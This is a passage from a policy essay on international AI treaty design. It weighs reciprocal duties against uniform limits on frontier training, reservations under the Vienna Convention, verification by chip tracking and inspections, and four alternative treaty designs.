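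The matching table would at least make such gaps public. Anyone could see that R had refused chip checks and that S had left its agreement with P off the list. Legislators could ask why, and companies could see which governments might ask to test their models. This would be an improvement on the November 2026 understanding on military AI between the US and China, which has no published text. But publicity may not change a government's mind, and a state that expects criticism may prefer to stay out of the convention.

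Countries could also strengthen their commitments later without a new treaty. If R withdrew its reservation, chip checks would apply to all three covered agreements, and the total would rise from five changes to seven. If R then opted in to tester access, the total would reach all nine possible changes. R would only need to send the depositary two notices, whereas changing its agreements bilaterally would require separate negotiations with P and Q.

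The tax instrument's one-way rule on reservations would stop R from going back, which may work badly for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields, and therefore to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out. For a limit on training, Finke suggests a right to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, partly because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time.

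The convention could let a state accept pairwise duties, such as tester access or chip checks, for a trial period of, say, two years, then renew or drop them. Partners could rely less on such a promise, but they would keep whatever they had learned from the tests. Incident notice should have no trial period, since a government might let it lapse just when it had something to report.

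## AI duties that cannot be settled pair by pair

A state can admit one partner's testers and refuse another's, but if it limits the size of the models its companies train, the limit holds for every partner. Suppose P promises Q that no company in P will use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and promises R nothing. Companies that comply train no model above that limit, so R gets the same restraint without having been promised it. If P also promises S a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, P's companies must keep all their models within the lower limit, and the limit promised to Q has no further effect.

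A limit on training is a collective duty. A state cannot vary it by partner, and it achieves little unless other states keep it too. Many proposed AI treaties centre on such a limit, or on checks that begin once a developer passes a threshold.

### What a reservation does to a shared limit

In the tax instrument, a government that reserves against a rule also loses the use of it against foreign companies. A government that reserved against a training limit would lose nothing comparable. Suppose P, Q and S accept a training limit and R reserves against it. R's companies can exceed the limit, but P, Q and S still observe it because they owe it to one another, so R benefits from their restraint.

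The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, dealt with duties like this in its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). Under guideline 4.2.5, if the nature of a duty means that states cannot apply it reciprocally, one state's reservation does not change the other parties' obligations. For example, if one state reserves against a fair trial rule in a human rights treaty, the other parties still owe fair trials to everyone in their courts. A training limit seems to fit the guideline too, so P would remain bound even though R was not.

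Pellet, a former chair of the commission, notes that its members never intended the guide to be binding. Article 21 of the Vienna Convention contains no such exception, so P could argue from the text that it owes R nothing. Winning that argument would gain P little, because it would still owe Q and S compliance with the limit.

The guide also covers whether R could make the reservation at all. Where a treaty contains many interdependent duties, the test in guideline 3.1.5.6 takes account of that interdependence, the importance of the provision and the reservation's impact on the treaty. Under that test, a reservation by the United States against a training limit would be hard to defend. A reservation by a state with no large data centres might pass, at least while it had none.

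Drafters can avoid the argument by forbidding reservations to the limit. They should not list permitted reservations, as the tax negotiators did. A United Nations report written for the commission explains that states cannot object to a reservation whose content the treaty fixes, so with such a list P, Q and S would have agreed beforehand to R's free ride.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention restricts side deals in a similar way. If the treaty is silent on this, P and Q could not agree to double the limit between themselves, because that would undermine its purpose for R and S. The treaty may allow such deals, so negotiators could legally write a matched training limit, but they would gain very little from it.

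Some breaches also cannot be answered pair by pair. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) observed that many multilateral treaties work mainly in the relations between pairs of parties. In such a treaty, a state that a breach specially affects can respond in kind. If Q shuts out P's testers, P can shut out Q's. But if Q breaks a limit on large training runs, P cannot respond in kind towards Q alone, because resuming its own runs would affect every party. Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's published text, covers treaties in which one party's material breach radically changes every other party's position. Disarmament agreements are the usual example. Any of those other parties may then suspend the treaty for itself, in whole or in part.

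That is fair to P, which should not have to hold back alone, but it means that one serious violation can release every state. The convention could set its own procedure instead, because Article 60 gives way to a treaty's own provisions on breach. Inspectors might first confirm the violation, and the offending state might then get thirty days to stop the training run before any other state was free to start one. Without such a clause, a state that wants to suspend its obligations must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

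States can owe a common duty to observe the limit and still use matching to decide how they check compliance. P might admit Q's inspectors directly but insist on an international team for R, much as the details of nuclear inspections vary from country to country.

### One pair in forty-five

Ten states form 45 pairs. If every pair except the United States and China matched on some duty, the matching table would show 44 matches out of 45, or 98 percent. The unmatched pair would be the only two states that host companies training frontier models. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of models from China, the next closest state.

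The number of pairs is even less informative for a training limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of frontier training happens in the US, 20 percent in China and 10 percent in the other eight states combined.

| States that accept the limit | Pairs that match | Share of frontier training under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All except the US and China | 28 of 45 | 10 percent |
| All except the US | 36 of 45 | 30 percent |
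| All except China | 36 of 45 | 80 percent |
| Only the US and China | 1 of 45 | 90 percent |

The tax instrument could work without the United States because a tax treaty between Finland and Japan, for example, is useful without it. But a training limit that covered only Finland and Japan would restrain almost nobody. Concessions in the text also do not guarantee that an important state will join. According to Broekhuijsen, the negotiators included Article 11, on a state's right to tax its own residents, at the request of the United States, which then did not sign.

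The concentration also makes agreement easier in one respect, since two governments could achieve most of what is needed. Scholefield and colleagues report that some proposals describe bilateral treaties as more feasible in the short term, and that the campaign group PauseAI gives priority to the US and China, followed by the EU. This is a good reason to try for a treaty between the US and China, but it doesn't support matching, which two states negotiating one limit do not need.

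### Training that moves elsewhere

A developer that faces a limit in one country may train its models in another, much as companies moved profits to places with weaker tax rules. In the tax instrument, Article 10, on branches in third countries, comes closest to addressing this problem.

Suppose a company in X opens a branch in Z, and the branch lends money to a borrower in Y. X exempts the branch's interest income, and Z taxes it at 5 percent. X would have charged 20 percent if the branch had been at home. Article 10 applies when the tax in Z is less than 60 percent of what X would have charged, which here means a rate below 12 percent. Y may then ignore the reduced rate in its treaty with X and collect its full tax on the interest. The article makes an exception for income connected with a real business that the branch runs, and Y may also grant relief on request after consulting X. Z has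 no duties under the article and may not know about it.

An AI convention would have to work in the same indirect way. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so the parties could not forbid Z from hosting a training run. They could bar their own companies from training above the limit anywhere, refuse to sell Z the chips, and keep models trained in Z out of their markets. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies states that meet its standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with states that lack one.

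A duty to refuse chip sales or limit training has to be the same for all parties. If P refuses to sell chips to Z but Q has opted out of that duty, Z buys through Q. The tax instrument made Article 10 optional, and about two-thirds of signatories rejected it. Each resulting gap cost a treasury some revenue, whereas a single gap in a training limit could defeat the limit for everyone.

Even a uniform rule would be weaker than Article 10. A tax inspector can look up the tax rate in Z, but a government would have to find out how much computation a foreign laboratory had used. Closing a market also matters only to developers that want to sell there, so it would not deter a state building a model for its own armed forces.

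The parties have time in their favour. Finke imagines an outside state that was well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit, and starts to build a frontier data centre. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months, but Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest completed construction, so that the parties can stay ahead. That period is short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers examined.

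The exit clause is meant to reassure states that joining will not leave them trapped while an outsider overtakes them. It does nothing to stop Z, and Finke would drop it if every state able to develop frontier AI signed. The calculation also depends on the limit, because a low limit would cover smaller data centres, which outsiders could build faster. Four months might then be too long.

### Who would check, and who would complain

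Tax officials and taxpayers apply tax treaties every day. When an inspector refuses a benefit, a company that disagrees can go to court, as the Irish aircraft lessors did in India. A government that failed to enforce a training limit would face no such challenge. A developer would sue if officials applied the limit too strictly, but not if they applied it too loosely, and the people a dangerous model might harm would probably not know it existed.

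That leaves other governments, and they need evidence. Scholefield and colleagues, reviewing the field in early 2025, sorted the ways of getting it into four categories. In order of feasibility, starting with the easiest, they were:

- customs and financial records, which trace sales of chips and other hardware;
- remote sensing, in which satellites and infrared cameras find data centres and analysts look for unusual electricity use;
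- inspections, either routine or at a rival's demand, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows;
- devices in the hardware, such as a unique identifier in each chip that an international registry can track, or software on the chip that detects when someone has linked too many together.

The hardware methods needed more research, and owners might have to modify or retire chips already in use. In July 2026 Finke still chose to assume that no party could halt another's training. Some researchers have proposed giving parties that power by having them hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, which they could withhold to stop development. Without that power, Finke expects states to comply mainly to avoid harming their reputations.

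Reputation is a weak incentive. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had submitted new national plans by September 2025, though the plans were due in February.

Companies that rent out computing power could fill part of the gap. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that governments require these companies to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training one huge model or running thousands of small ones. A cloud provider would know more, but a developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud provider.

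States would also have to agree on which computation counts toward a threshold. Researchers disagree about whether to include only a model's initial training or also the computation developers later use to improve and run it. If the threshold covered only initial training, developers would have an incentive to shift work to the later stages.

The most thorough tests of an AI model need access to its inner workings and staff with security clearances, so a national AI institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other states would then have to trust its results. Pairs of states could choose whose results to accept, but that would not work if the tests decided whether a developer had to pause, because one lenient institute would be enough to let a dangerous model through.

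Governments think the tax system worth having even though it does not catch every abuse. A training limit could also work with imperfect checks if they were likely to reveal large violations before the developer finished training. Scholefield and colleagues think an international body might conduct inspections to reduce suspicion between states, with each state responsible for enforcing the rules at home. The convention could also let employees and rival developers report suspected breaches to that body, which would have to investigate. Rivals would have a motive to watch one another, though some would make false accusations.

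### Slow treaties and unsettled rules

Excluding the slowest, states took an average of 27 months to ratify the tax instrument, nearly four times the American lead over China in frontier AI. A limit on AI that seemed strict at signing might be irrelevant by the time it bound any state.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can avoid the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Some national constitutions restrict this, and any state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to join, so its partners cannot rely on it much. Provisional application would at least let inspections and reporting begin while parliaments debated.

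The rules must also be easy to change, which is one reason for the parties to meet every year. Amending the tax instrument requires a specially called conference and then acceptance by each state. Broekhuijsen calls the articles that allow such conferences "hollow promises", because states are more willing to give up a short-term advantage when they expect to deal with each other repeatedly.

Speed might matter less if states knew what rules they wanted. The tax negotiators had agreed on almost all their rules before they started, and Broekhuijsen argues that those rules mostly avoided open conflict over which country would get the tax. Some were broad enough that a country could expect to lose under one treaty and gain under another. Others left the hard question for two states to settle later, or changed little. Broekhuijsen put the new rules on permanent establishments in that last group,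 describing them as clarifications of what many already accepted. Many rich states still rejected them, which suggests that even a small disagreement can prevent a match.

The stakes in a training limit are larger and easier to see. If Washington and Beijing both capped training at the level American companies had already reached, Chinese companies could use the pause to catch up. If the limit instead froze every company at its current level, China would stay behind. Neither government could expect a later gain to make up for its loss.

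Experts also disagree about the substance of these duties, including who should have to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI evaluations, wants tests that would convince the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make the developer show that its model is safe, though they concede that nobody can yet do this fully. When little is known about a model, these positions lead to opposite results.

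Governments have mostly avoided such questions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that their talks up to mid-2025 produced soft-law commitments, and that only a few states took part continuously in the most important efforts. A UN advisory body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but found no comprehensive global framework for putting them into practice.

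But an international agreement does not need every answer at the start. The 1985 ozone convention committed states to research but imposed no binding cuts, which came with the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for that order and would set restrictions first and the conditions for lifting them later.

### Four designs for a shared limit

Matching alone cannot deliver a training limit, but negotiators have other models. The table compares four of them on the six objections.

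| Objection | Uniform duties that start once enough states join | Framework convention with protocols | Most-favoured-nation clauses | Uniform core with matched annexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit cannot vary by partner | Answered | Answered among states in the same protocol | Not answered | Answered |
| A few states matter most | Answered, if the treaty names them | Not answered | Not answered | Answered, if the core waits for them |
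| Training can move outside | Partly, through trade rules | Partly, if a protocol covers it | Not answered | Partly, through trade rules in the core |
| Nobody checks or complains | Only if the treaty creates inspectors | Only if a protocol creates them | Slightly: more states can complain | Only if the core creates inspectors |
| Ratification is slow | Made worse by holdouts | Partly: the framework can start early | Partly: good terms spread without new talks | Partly: the annexes can start early |
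| States lack agreed rules | Not answered, unless they postpone part of the problem | Answered by postponing it | Not answered | Partly: the annexes need less agreement |

### One set of duties for everyone

Under the first design, every party accepts the same limit, but the treaty binds nobody until key states have joined. Negotiators can name those states, for example the US and China, or require parties that together account for a minimum share of the activity being limited. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it entered into force less than a year after governments adopted it. An AI treaty could take effect once states hosting 90 percent of large-scale AI computing have joined, if someone could measure that share.

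The condition protects early joiners from restraining themselves alone. It also lets each indispensable state delay everybody, and the risk of delay grows with every state added to the list. It does not stop a state from leaving later. The US joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and then gave notice of withdrawal again. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. The International Law Commission reasoned that negotiators who want a continuing minimum can easily write one into the treaty. For example, the Convention on the Political Rights of Women lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties.

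A training limit needs a clause like that, but one that depends on which parties leave as well as how many. The Washington Naval Treaty, which capped warships after the First World War, contained a severe version. After a minimum period, any party could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave that notice after several parties had broken the treaty in letter or spirit. Finke still considers the treaty a relative success.

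The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is of this kind, although they call it "conditional" for a different reason. A developer would have to pause only if a national AI institute audited its model and found the risk unacceptable. Audits would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve, and auditors would have access to at least some of the model's inner workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below set levels. Accredited private firms could audit security and management. The treaty would make no exception for an international research laboratory, though some other proposals would allow one to go further than companies.

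This answers the objection about partners, since every state owes the same duties. It only partly answers the objection about enforcement, because the institute that orders a pause may belong to the government that least wants one. Scholefield and colleagues say that the US and China would have to be parties. To attract states in general, they favour trade advantages and a share in AI's benefits, which seem likelier to appeal to countries without leading developers than to the US and China, which have them.

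Finke recommends a five-year treaty under which states would cap the computation that developers may use for training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

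Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental treaties, or groups of them, and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for states that want to leave early. The five-year plan is meant to fill that gap, and it lets states restrict training before they agree on what safe development would look like. The deadline is its weak point. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed limit to expire could spend the last years preparing to expand, and that lobbying would concentrate on the vote. A cap on computation would also only slow AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under the cap.

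Both papers assume that Washington and Beijing want an agreement. Finke also assumes that they regard AI as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. The two governments' present dialogue and incident channel fall well short of that.

### A framework filled in later

A framework convention requires less of states at the beginning and leaves the precise duties to protocols. Each protocol binds all its members to the same duties, so they do not make different promises to different partners under it. This design also suits a subject on which states have not agreed the rules.

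The danger of a framework convention is that the later steps are never taken. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas would reduce this risk by listing the likely protocols in the convention, setting a timetable for negotiating each, and immediately creating the body that verifies compliance. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have suggested nine protocols for an AI convention. A state could still join the framework and decline the protocol on training. If that state were the US or China, the protocol would achieve little, however many others signed. The tax instrument also allows protocols, but without regular meetings, states have no obvious occasion to write them.

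### Passing on the best terms

A most-favoured-nation clause, common in investment treaties, obliges a state to give one partner any better terms it gives another. *A Global Treaty Override?*, an article on the limits of the tax instrument, considers putting such a clause into tax treaties and suggests that over time it would produce something like a multilateral treaty without anyone having to negotiate one.

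If P sends full AI test results to Q and has promised R most-favoured treatment, R gets full results as well, even if P does not trust R with them or R has sent only summaries in return. A cautious government would therefore give Q less.

R already benefits from a training limit that P has promised Q, so the clause would add little beyond a legal right for R to complain if P's companies broke the limit. But the clause can extend only existing promises, so it would not give US partners a limit if the US has promised one to no one.

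### A uniform core with matched annexes

The remaining design divides the duties between a core and annexes. The core would contain the duties that lose their value if states vary them, namely the training limit, the rule on chips and models from outside states, and the inspections. The core would allow no reservations and would take effect only when the US and China had both ratified. Tester access, shared test results and checks on exported chips would go into annexes, where two states' choices would decide what applied between them.

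The annexes could take effect before the core. Incident notice, which should be compulsory for every party, and the protection of partners' model weights could also start as soon as a handful of states had ratified. Some matched duties would help prepare for the limit. For example, two governments that had exchanged testers for three years would know more about each other's laboratories and be better able to judge whether to believe a report from them.

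Drafters would have to stop states from joining an AI convention without accepting any of its three annexes. They could follow the International Labour Organization's convention on minimum standards of social security, which lets a state reject whole parts of the text but requires it to apply a minimum number. The AI convention might likewise require each party to accept at least one annex.

They should also fix the wording of every reservation to an annex, so that the depositary could fill in the matching table without waiting for objections. The United Nations report on reservations describes a 1977 arbitration about the English Channel, which involved a treaty that allowed reservations to most of its articles without saying what they could contain. Eleven states had objected to reservations under that treaty. The tribunal refused to treat the other parties as having accepted all such reservations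 in advance, because that would come close to letting states "write their own treaty".

The harder decision is whether a state that refuses the core should still benefit from the annexes. Letting it benefit gives it less reason to accept the training limit, but if it is excluded, its partners lose its test results as well as its restraint. Most governments would find access to advanced chips the hardest advantage to give up, so exporters might reserve it for members of the core. They should not restrict incident notice in the same way, because neighbours would most need warnings from a state that has refused any limit on training.
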